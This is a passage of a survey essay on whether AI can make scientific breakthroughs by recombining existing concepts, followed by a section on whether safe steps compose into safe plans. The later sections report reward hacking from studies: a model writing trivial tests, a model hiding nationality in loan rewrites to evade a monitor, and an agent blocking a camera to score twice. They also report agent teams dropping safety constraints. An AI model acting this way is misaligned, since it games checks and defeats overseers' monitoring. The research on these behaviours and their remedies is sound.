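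A new idea can displace its rivals and still be a combination of existing ideas. The light bulb displaced the candle, and Youn and colleagues list it as a combination of electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. Another of the ten breakthroughs, simulated annealing, added a gradual cooling schedule to an algorithm from physics, which made it a powerful general method for finding good solutions to hard problems. The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture combined number theory with plane geometry and displaced Erdős's grid as the best arrangement known. Li and colleagues concede that all creative thinking involves some form of recombination.

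They mainly disagree with the advice to search widely. They think breakthroughs tend to come from people who study the dominant idea on a topic closely and find where it fails. The nanotechnology patents and the Nobel-winning papers fit this view. If it is right, a program that looks for new ideas by pairing distant concepts at random would be searching the wrong combinations.

Li and colleagues extended the argument to AI in 2024. They doubted that language models would produce breakthroughs, since not all problems of innovation are combinatorial, and wrote that in their experiments the models struggled with the same conflict between recombining and displacing existing ideas as human scientists do. But the experiments used three models only to measure how far apart research fields are in meaning, as another way to score the novelty of papers that people had written. No model tried to produce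 an idea, so the results provide little evidence about what a model could discover.

### Counting components that have no name yet

Thagard's 200 cases include only successes, and nearly every failed idea is a combination too, so the cases can't show how often combinations succeed. Anyone deciding whether to spend money on testing combinations needs to know that rate. But the successes are enough to estimate how many discoveries a system limited to familiar components could have reached, because we can look at what went into them. The patent record is the best evidence of this kind, and it suggests that such a system could have reached most discoveries, though most patents are minor.

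How often the greatest discoveries combined existing ideas is much less certain, because every method of counting needs a list of components, and a new concept is missing from the list when it matters most. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026) describes a system that predicts promising pairs of concepts. The paper notes that the system's list includes only concepts that occur at least nine times, so it may miss those that are just emerging. The system may also miss ideas that need three or more concepts at once. Researchers who study novelty often separate it from originality, the first appearance of a concept, theory or method. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* makes this distinction but measures only novelty, as most of the large studies do.

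Such a count can miss the part of a paper that people remember. The seven references in Turing's paper cover the logic he started from, but not his imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A historian could argue that Turing combined familiar notions, such as a clerk following rules and a strip of paper, or that he created a concept that logic had lacked. A table of journals or patent codes can't settle that question, so someone has to examine the parts of the discovery by hand, as the nine mathematicians did with the unit distance proof.

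## Whether some discoveries needed new concepts

A system limited to familiar components could not make a discovery that needed a concept nobody could have assembled from earlier ones. Boden's category of transformational creativity includes such discoveries. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether any exist, mostly in relation to physicists and young children.

### Four views of new concepts

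Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a revolution changes the meaning of words that scientists keep using. Before Copernicus, "planet" included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Mass is constant in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Kuhn therefore denied that physicists can strictly derive Newton's laws from Einstein's, although the equations nearly agree at low speeds. If meanings change like this, nobody can reach the new theory by rearranging sentences of the old one.

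The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than those they already have. To learn what a new word means, a person guesses what it applies to and checks the guess. Suppose "blick" means "red or round". To guess correctly, the learner must already be able to think "red or round", so learning the word doesn't give them a new concept. On this view, any concept that a person can't build from earlier ones must be innate or acquired in some way other than learning. For many years Fodor accepted that this makes most everyday concepts innate.

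The psychologist Susan Carey answered with a study of how children learn numbers, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Two-year-olds can often recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what most of the words mean. They learn what "one" means, then "two" some months later, then "three". At about four they grasp that each word in the list means one more than the word before, and the rest of the list makes sense at once. Until then, the words had served as placeholders, symbols in a fixed order that the child later filled with meaning. Carey calls this process bootstrapping and holds that nothing in the two-year-old's mind could have expressed "seven". Fodor reviewed the book and objected that a child can't notice the rule without already having the idea of "one more".

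In *Creating Scientific Concepts* (2008), Nancy Nersessian, who studies how scientists think, followed James Clerk Maxwell's papers on electricity and magnetism and found a series of imagined machines, each a modest change to the last.

### Maxwell's field

In the 1850s, many physicists assumed that magnets and electric charges act on one another directly across empty space, as Newton's gravity seemed to. Michael Faraday instead pictured lines of force filling the space around a magnet, like the curves that iron filings form. The lines seemed to pull along their length and push one another apart sideways.

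In 1861 Maxwell asked what kind of mechanical medium would behave that way. A fluid full of tiny whirlpools would, if their axes lay along the lines, because a spinning body of fluid bulges at its middle and shortens along its axis. But neighboring whirlpools spinning in the same direction rub against each other where they touch. Machine builders solve that problem by putting an idle wheel between two gears, so Maxwell put a layer of small rolling particles between the whirlpools. A stream of these particles could represent an electric current. If the whirlpools on one side sped up, they would push the particles along, which matched Faraday's finding that a changing magnetic field drives a current.

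To cover static electricity as well, Maxwell made the whirlpools elastic, so that the particles could shift slightly and spring back. An elastic medium carries waves. Using electrical measurements by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch, he calculated that these waves would travel at about 311,000 kilometers a second. The best measurement he had of the speed of light was about 315,000 kilometers a second. He concluded that light is a wave in the same medium that produces electricity and magnetism. A few years later he published the theory again, keeping the equations but no longer relying on the whirlpools and wheels.

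Nersessian calls such constructions hybrid models, because they obey constraints from both electromagnetism and the physics of fluids and machines, and match neither exactly. Maxwell could borrow Faraday's lines, the physics of fluids and elastic solids, and the idle wheel, but not the modern concept of a field, a quantity that exists at every point of empty space, stores energy and obeys its own equations. He still thought that a mechanical medium carried the field, and physicists gave up that medium only after 1905. The concept took several people about half a century to form.

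Maxwell's work suggests that combining familiar steps can produce a new concept, since each step toward his equations was an ordinary analogy for a physicist of the time, and the result was a concept that none of the parts contained. But Maxwell then discarded the mechanical model that had led him to the equations, and Einstein later discarded the ether. A system that only combined familiar parts would have kept both.

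### Einstein's two theories

Special relativity, of 1905, also depended on giving something up. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had an equation for how time in a moving system relates to time in a system at rest:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the speed of the moving system and c is the speed of light. Tom Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, notes that Poincaré treated t′ as fictitious, while Einstein took it to be "time plain and simple". The meaning of t′ changed while the symbol stayed the same, as Kuhn would expect. The symbol also resembled one of Carey's placeholders, since physicists calculated with it for years before anyone said what it was. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, adds that Lorentz's theory and Einstein's at first explained the known experiments about equally well. Scoring a system only on its predictions would not have favored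 Einstein's theory then.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses special relativity as an objection to AI discovery because it required abandoning the concepts of 1905 rather than recombining them. But abandoning an assumption is easy to state as a step. Newton had explicitly assumed absolute time, and Poincaré had questioned in print whether it makes sense to say that two distant events happen at the same time. There were few assumptions to drop, but only Einstein dropped absolute time and accepted everything that followed.

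General relativity took longer. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, describes its development, drawing on the historian John Norton's work. In 1907, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and by 1912 he had inferred that gravity bends light and slows clocks. He then saw that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and asked the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for help.

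In 1913 the two set out what the theory had to satisfy, in effect seven requirements, one of which was that it reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Grossmann came very close to the right equations but concluded that they failed this test. The fault lay in an assumption about what a weak, unchanging gravitational field looks like. Einstein spent two years on a clumsy substitute before he returned to the earlier approach, and in November 1915 he presented four papers in four weeks. The last contained the equations

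R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κT_ik

The left side of Einstein's field equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. Most parts of general relativity have an identifiable source.

| Part of the theory | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Inertial mass equals gravitational mass, so all bodies fall alike | Experiments from Newton (to one part in 1,000) to Eötvös (one part in a billion) |
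| Gravity as a field with its own equation | Maxwell's theory, and Poisson's equation for Newtonian gravity |
| Space and time as one four-dimensional whole | Hermann Minkowski, 1908 |
| Geometry of curved spaces | Bernhard Riemann, 1854, and the calculus that others built on it |
| Energy, momentum and pressure in one mathematical object | Max von Laue's stress-energy tensor |
| Free fall as the undisturbed state, with gravity as the shape of spacetime | No earlier source |

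Even the last row has partial precedents. Newton proved that if a group of bodies all undergo the same acceleration in the same direction, they move among themselves as if nothing were acting on them. This is the falling-person idea applied to mechanics. William Clifford, an English mathematician, suggested in the 1870s that matter might be a kind of curvature in space. Neither extended the idea to light and clocks or had the concept of spacetime. The new part of general relativity is therefore small compared with the borrowed parts, but without it nobody had a reason to combine the borrowed ones.

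### How large a component is

Whether general relativity counts as a combination of familiar parts depends on how finely one divides it. If the parts can be as small as words or logical symbols, every discovery that anyone can write down is a combination, including "Matter curves spacetime, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths through it", so calling a discovery a combination is uninformative. If the parts must be whole theories, hardly any discovery counts, since nobody could get general relativity just by putting Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's electromagnetism and Riemann's geometry side by side.

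This choice can mislead, as an early AI program shows. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician combined and varied simple ideas, kept the results that seemed interesting, and reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. Djajadikerta explains that many of these concepts were already implicit in the program's notation. Lenat had supplied components of a convenient size, so small random changes often produced something meaningful.

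The most useful size for a component is whatever a particular model already handles reliably. A researcher would take a model trained only on text from before the discovery, write new problems that require each part of the discovery, and count a part as a component if the model solves, say, 95% of its problems. Riemann's geometry would have been a component for Grossmann in 1911 but not for Einstein. The discovery is compositional for that model if an expert can lay it out as a chain of such components. Unlike the claim about words, the claim that a discovery is compositional in this sense can be false. The researcher has to fix the threshold and the problems beforehand, since otherwise anything the model solves will look familiar in hindsight.

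Using an idea is easier than thinking of it, so the researcher would also need to measure how often the model proposes each step unprompted. A step that comes up once in a million attempts adds about 20 bits in Gowers's measure of difficulty. A chain could consist entirely of steps the model can use reliably and still include one this rare, as general relativity perhaps does.

This also suggests a way to settle much of the disagreement between Fodor and Carey, at least for the purposes of search. Fodor asked what a mind could express, but a searcher also cares about how long the expression is. For example, there are 10^40 possible ten-step chains drawn from 10,000 ideas. If someone names a useful four-step pattern within the chain being sought, that chain becomes seven steps long, and there are only about 10^28 chains of that length to search. The new concept expresses nothing that the old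 ones couldn't, but it makes the search about a trillion times shorter.

### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity. The argument uses a division of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans. Deduction is reasoning from "all the beans in this bag are white" and "these beans are from this bag" to "these beans are white". Induction is concluding from a handful of white beans that the whole bag is white. Abduction is guessing at an explanation, such as that white beans on a table came from the bag of white beans beside them. Zahavy also uses "abduction" to mean inventing a new general rule.

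He first argues that induction could not have produced the theory. Newton's laws fitted the data extremely well, apart from a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none left to reduce, and might have explained the drift with the extra planet. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because it draws consequences from axioms, and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration was itself an axiom.

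That leaves abduction, which Zahavy thinks Einstein carried out by imagining physical sensations. Einstein imagined that someone in a sealed elevator accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. Language models manipulate descriptions of such experiences without having had them, so Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of abduction. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, where they could, for example, cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and says mathematics may need a different kind of grounding.

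He also concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that an AI looking for inconsistencies could notice that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He even classes proposing a field theory of gravity modeled on Maxwell's as deduction, though it looks more like analogy. He thinks a system could have found the 1913 error by testing subsets of the assumptions, and seven assumptions have only 128 subsets. So his argument depends on the 1907 idea and a few others like it.

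It is hard to show that a model trained on text could not reach that idea. Zahavy offers no experiment, and in his argument about error signals he treats physics as a table of measurements. But a language model learns from what physicists wrote, including complaints about action at a distance and Ernst Mach's attack on Newton's absolute space. Many books also describe what falling feels like.

### Replies to Zahavy

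*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that Einstein's route to his equations was not the only one. Richard Feynman later reached them largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and assuming that a certain type of massless particle carries gravity. So bodily imagination does not appear to be necessary in every case. The example is limited as evidence of what an AI could have done in 1915, because Feynman knew what answer to expect and used physics that did not exist then. But it does show that a result that takes a leap from one set of components may take only ordinary steps from another.

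*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to measure the jump by dividing it into four steps and testing 14 models on the first two, using 259 problems with provably correct answers. Each problem has a standard answer that a model would give by default and constraints that can make it wrong. Several models correctly rejected the standard answer, but the researchers had given them the constraints and the form of the answer, and much of Einstein's achievement was finding the constraints.

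In an online discussion of what language models lack, one participant gave a more practical reply. They argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly through society, so a system could become far more capable than people just by using existing concepts well. Maxwell's theory is an example of this slow spread, since Heinrich Hertz produced the waves it predicted only in the late 1880s, more than 20 years after the theory. Another participant doubted that models used even existing concepts well, which was reasonable at the time, but the AI proofs of 2026 have largely answered that doubt.

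Those results bear on only some of Zahavy's claims. His claim in January that AI was rapidly conquering deduction has clearly held up, and it seems to hold in physics too. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished theoretical problems that each take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them.

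The mathematical results also weaken the idea that models can only work with concepts people give them. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the disproof of the unit distance conjecture real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions, though he adds that it did not make a leap like Einstein's (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article about a feature in *Nature*). The model also worked against a widely held belief, which is a mild form of abandoning it.

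However, none of the famous 2026 results tests Zahavy's central claim, because people had already stated the problems, whereas Einstein had to decide that a theory with almost no known errors needed replacing. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes a related criticism of the framework, arguing that none of Peirce's three types of reasoning alone explains where new mathematical content comes from, but that Zahavy was right to ask where new rules come from.

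### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026 training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for transformative discoveries in general. Such tests would address the grain problem, because the training text would define what was familiar.

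Telling a modern model to forget what came later does not reliably work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it is only causally connected to the question. Researchers therefore have to train new models on old text. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation of 1905. Mostly it failed, and its answers were plausible period prose that showed no grasp of the physics. Hla had described Einstein's elevator thought experiment to it, so lacking that idea alone can't explain its failure on general relativity.

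The largest such model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of English from before 1931. They gave it a standard test of Python programming, which no text of the period could have taught it. For each problem, they showed the model a few example programs and allowed it 100 attempts. It solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. For its best solution, it was given a program that encodes a message by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This changed only one character but suggests some understanding of inverse operations. Scores improved slowly as models of this kind got larger.

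Leaks of later text into the training data are a persistent problem. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. Leaks can happen when a book's date is wrong or a modern editor has added an introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for them with 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, and whether the model can recall the event when asked. Correct answers about events after the cutoff point to leaks. On average, the descriptions did become more improbable around the models' cutoff dates, as they should in a clean model, but a few documents about the discovery being tested could still have leaked.

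The weakness of these models is a bigger limitation. Levine and colleagues estimated in April that the available historical text could eventually be enough to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Today's strongest systems are far better than that, and a 1911 cutoff would leave even less text. If a date-limited model discovered relativity, that would be strong evidence that the components already existed. Failure would be much weaker evidence that they were missing, because a modern model of the same size would probably fail at the derivation even if it were given the assumptions.

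Two other designs avoid the shortage of old text. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms and has modern models solve them, though a model might still recognize a discovery. ARIA (2026), the British government's research funding agency, puts AI agents in simulated worlds and has them find the hidden rules. The rules are invented, so models can't learn them from training text. In early runs where old logs were visible, however, some agents looked through earlier attempts instead of experimenting. Another idea from the online discussion is to remove a single concept, such as angular momentum, from a modern training set while keeping momentum and rotation, then test whether the model can use the concept after a few examples. This would be expensive, but the model would otherwise stay strong.

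### Concepts that AI systems form themselves

A network can learn to predict well without learning the concept a person would use to make the same predictions. In the orbit study that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. According to Djajadikerta, it predicted planets' paths accurately but had no representation of gravity, only a patchwork of regularities that worked. When Mullainathan and his colleagues tried to extract a law of gravitation from it, they got different wrong laws for different solar systems.

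A system does better if someone has already chosen the right variables. AI Feynman, a program that searches for the simplest equation that fits a dataset, found all 100 equations in a test drawn from Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software found 71. The test data were clean and already described in terms of quantities such as mass and distance. Choosing those quantities can be the hard part. Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who found that cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London fell with height above the Thames and blamed bad air. An AI trained on his tables could have predicted the next outbreak without discovering a germ in the water, since no column recorded one. A model trained on the medical writing of the time would have had a better chance, because John Snow had already suggested in print that contaminated water spread the disease.

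Naming useful patterns is one way for a program to build its own concepts. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solves small programming problems, looks for fragments that its solutions share, and saves each one as a new function. Starting from basic operations on lists and numbers, it built the operations of vector algebra and then used them to write down textbook laws of physics. As Fodor would say, everything it learned could be expressed in its original vocabulary, but many of the laws would have been too long to find without the intermediate functions.

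The best evidence that an AI can form concepts that people lack comes from chess. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such concepts inside AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a pattern that is stronger in positions where the concept applies. To find candidates, they compared sequences of moves that AlphaZero's search chose with ones it rejected.

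They then discarded most of the candidates. A concept had to be teachable, so they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether its choices improved in new positions. The concept also had to be new, so they dropped patterns that AlphaZero's activity on human games could account for just as well. Finally, they gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's answers, and gave them new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The sample was small, and without a comparison group, some of the gain could have come from practice.

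The researchers suggested that AlphaZero differs from strong players partly because it lacks their assumptions about which ideas suit which positions. If so, some of its concepts may be unusual combinations of familiar ones. But AlphaZero learned its concepts through self-play, the kind of training that a generative prior is meant to restrain. Teaching grandmasters the concepts is a slower way to bring them within the prior. Once grandmasters understand a concept and write about it, later models can learn it from that text, and a model that stays close to human writing can then use it as a component.

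## Whether safe steps add up to a safe result

Familiar steps help with safety only if the result built from them is also safe. In a formal proof, if every line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, the last line is true whenever the axioms are, no matter how long or strange the proof is. The hope is that safety carries over from the steps to the whole plan in a similar way, so that people could accept a long plan if each step were something an ordinary, decent person might do.

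One argument describes a case where safe steps would certainly add up to a safe result. The officials of a government are replaced, one at a time, with software copies that no test could tell from the originals. If the country then developed differently, that difference would itself tell them apart, so the copied government must be as safe as the human one. The argument requires perfect copies and an arrangement of people that already exists. It doesn't cover a system that combines thousands of imitated people in a way no organization has tried, because there is no human original to compare it with.

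### What an imitator aims at

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a single AI trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let everyone die if they did. An AI that seized control and caused extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, so training a system to be indistinguishable from people pushes it toward safe behavior.

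Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator developing goals of its own. One is that an imitator might learn "do this optimally" because it is simpler than "do this as a person would", and that the optimal way to do most things starts with taking over the world. They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world would notice that nobody in its training data plans like that. Another is that a part with hidden goals might imitate people well during training to survive until people put the system to use. They answer that during training such a part would only be passing on the work of whichever part does the imitating, which a rock could do, so training would use its parameters for something more useful.

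These arguments about what training would probably produce have no experiments behind them, and they concern extinction rather than smaller harms. They cover only systems that developers train purely to imitate and whose outputs people use without selecting among them. A program that runs ten thousand imitators and keeps whatever scores best is no longer built to be indistinguishable from a person, and neither is a reasoning model trained on rewards. Cohen and Hutter accept that some other kinds of AI are dangerous.

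### Good parts and a bad program

Iterated amplification relies on people to split tasks, which becomes hard as the tasks grow. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the splitting to a planner, a reasoning model that may be smarter than people. The planner divides a hard task into subtasks simple enough for an AI of about human ability, which solves each one and scores how well the solution fits human values. The planner then joins the solutions, and a rule-based program checks the result for correctness. The planner's reward in reinforcement learning is the correctness score plus the sum of the subtask scores. People regularly retrain the human-level AI on tasks they can judge, so the system keeps up as their values change.

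Nobody scores the finished solution for alignment with human values. Mai and colleagues rely on a hypothesis they call part-to-complete generalization, which is that if the subtask solutions are aligned with human values, the assembled solution is too. They expect this to hold to some extent, because a planner trained on the scores may learn the intent behind them. They have not tested the hypothesis and call for others to measure it.

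Their own example shows how safe steps can add up to a bad result. An AI has to book dinner for a group, using three harmless subtasks: asking one person which restaurants they like, finding a restaurant that suits everyone, and booking a table at a given restaurant. A sensible program asks every guest, finds a restaurant that suits them all, and books one table. A worse program asks each guest in turn, books a table at every restaurant that guest names, and only then looks for one that suits everyone. With eight guests who each name five restaurants, the worse program makes 40 bookings.

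Both programs earn the same subtask scores because they use the same subtasks. Both would also pass a correctness check that tests only whether the group has a table everyone likes. The fault is in a few lines that control when the booking happens, and the human-level AI never evaluates those lines.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a small example to prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. One agent has ability A, another has ability B, and a forbidden result requires both, so the agents can reach it only together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) likewise argues that checking each agent separately, even if someone could do it, would reveal nothing about what the agents can do as a group. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have long known the pattern. It seems to have many opportunities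 to occur, since 42.6% of the 900 records of multi-tool tasks that Spera examined contained a step that needed several earlier results at once, though most such steps are harmless. The proofs rule out a guarantee that safe parts make a safe whole, but they don't establish how often the whole is unsafe.

### The Chinese room, reversed

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in an exchange with Paul Christiano about amplification. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces fluent replies by following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Searle took this to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky instead argued that if the room as a whole understands Chinese and the person inside does not, then the person is "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant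 orders". For the same reason, a crowd of kind people working the parts of a computer by hand would not make its program kind.

He gave an example with agents who each work for a single day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. If they somehow did, no agent would understand the method, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or ill.

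Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole, and said his argument had never depended on such a guarantee. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. He thought the real disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided up, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

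This is a good reply because it replaces a vague question about whether goodness adds up with a narrower one about what the system selects for, and where. It is also hard to satisfy, because many ways of making a group of weak agents much more capable, such as drafting many answers and keeping the best, select for something. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a group that keeps whatever its members approve of could become clever enough to exploit their weaknesses. Christiano conceded that such a group would face the original problem again.

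### Selecting for what looks good

A later debate about whether people could hand alignment research to AI included a numerical example of the danger. Of all possible proposals of 10,000 bits, about 1,250 characters of text, perhaps 2^200 would look promising to a reviewer, and perhaps 2^100 of those would work. A system that picks at random among the promising ones would find a working one about once in 10^30 attempts. Picking more carefully for promise does not help, since the proposals that fail look promising too.

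The numbers are invented, and Christiano objected that the same count applies to people, even though it is not true that nearly all of their convincing proposals are worthless. The usual answer is that people do not pick proposals at random. Someone trying to find the truth considers only a small part of the space, and much of that part is sound. This is a strong argument for a generative prior, since a system that thinks much like such people would draw from the same part.

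More careful judging also helps. One participant guessed that 2^300 bad proposals might pass a quick check during training, 2^200 might pass a month of expert study, and 2^150 might pass five years of it. Even by that generous guess, the bad proposals left after five years would outnumber the sound ones by a factor of 2^50.

Selection, like repeated drafting, can pull a system out of the good corner without any odd-looking step. If the system always picks from the better half of the things a person might do, as ranked by a judge, each step would look like the work of a person having a slightly lucky day. But each pick can double an action's probability, so after 100 steps a sequence can be 2^100 times as likely as it was without selection. The same factor separated the promising proposals from the working ones. Selection might close that gap if the judge could recognize sound reasoning at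 every step, but if the judge responds to what sounds good, it would make the proposals more persuasive.

Selecting once, among complete plans, avoids the buildup. But the gain is small, as with best-of-n sampling, and taking a plan from the better half will rarely produce a breakthrough.

### Approving each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, attack the problem in training. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the rewards that come later, so a system can learn to take a first step whose only use is to make cheating possible at the second. Under their method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the system learns to maximize only

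reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what actually happens. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

The Google DeepMind researchers tried MONA in three small settings where ordinary reinforcement learning leads to cheating. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the code was better.

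The second setting had the model rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an English teacher with identical figures as having "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

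In the third, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original released data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

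With MONA, an overseer can see the point of each step, but the whole plan may still be longer or better than any a person would make. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA can outperform people because judging a step is easier than thinking of it. They accept that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA". An overseer might also have rejected the decisive step in the unit distance proof, which Jacob Tsimerman had considered and found too frightening to pursue. Losing a proof this way would be needless, because a computer can check the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA for current systems, where they judge the dangers still limited.

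MONA's protection depends on approving steps without using their outcomes. In one loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model finished the task, and the hidden signals came back. A program that runs a MONA-trained model a thousand times and keeps the run with the best outcome would probably bring back some of the same pressure. MONA also doesn't help with single-step cheating, such as flattering a user.

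Good approval is also hard to supply. The 99.9% figure came from an overseer with perfect knowledge of the game. Heath replaced that overseer with a model that had learned to predict good behavior from examples. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were far shorter than the original ones, so this agent may have been too weak either to cheat or to succeed.

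### Groups of agents that behave worse than one

Teams of AI agents offer a more direct test, since every agent in the team is a model that behaves fairly well alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams did better on their business goals but followed ethical rules less closely. Agents working on a narrow piece of the problem tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole.

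Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first goal, would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, knowing that a missed case was fatal.

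When Anthropic's Mythos Preview ran as a team of one manager and eight programmers, it caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than when it ran as a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model behaves alone or from how a team did on another task.

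The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that someone else will call for help. A programmer who has to write one module may never run the finished program, and may ignore a fault in someone else's module. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had noticed harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. Single agents outscored teams by 24 points on average across the models, but by only 4 once the analysis took these three behaviors into account. The evidence was weaker for the news task.

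Having agents review one another's work made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This also worked in a third set of tasks, on consulting proposals. All the models were from Anthropic, and the researchers treated the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable for missed sepsis but would not be for every trade-off.

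*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, each serving a different person while sharing a limited resource, with one agent that serves everybody. The table shows average results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The clinic result is instead the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient they displaced.

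| What the agents shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per person, able to talk | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | A leader told to rank jobs by value, which beat the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | Giving the agents the order of priority and dropping the last change (97%) |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter instructions on booking and on using information from relatives (95%) |

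In a fourth setting, agents placed a group's food order or booked its trip, and one person had made a special request. A single agent honored the request about twice as often as a team did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. Letting only a leader place the order did no better than trying again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while a plain rerun fixed 46%.

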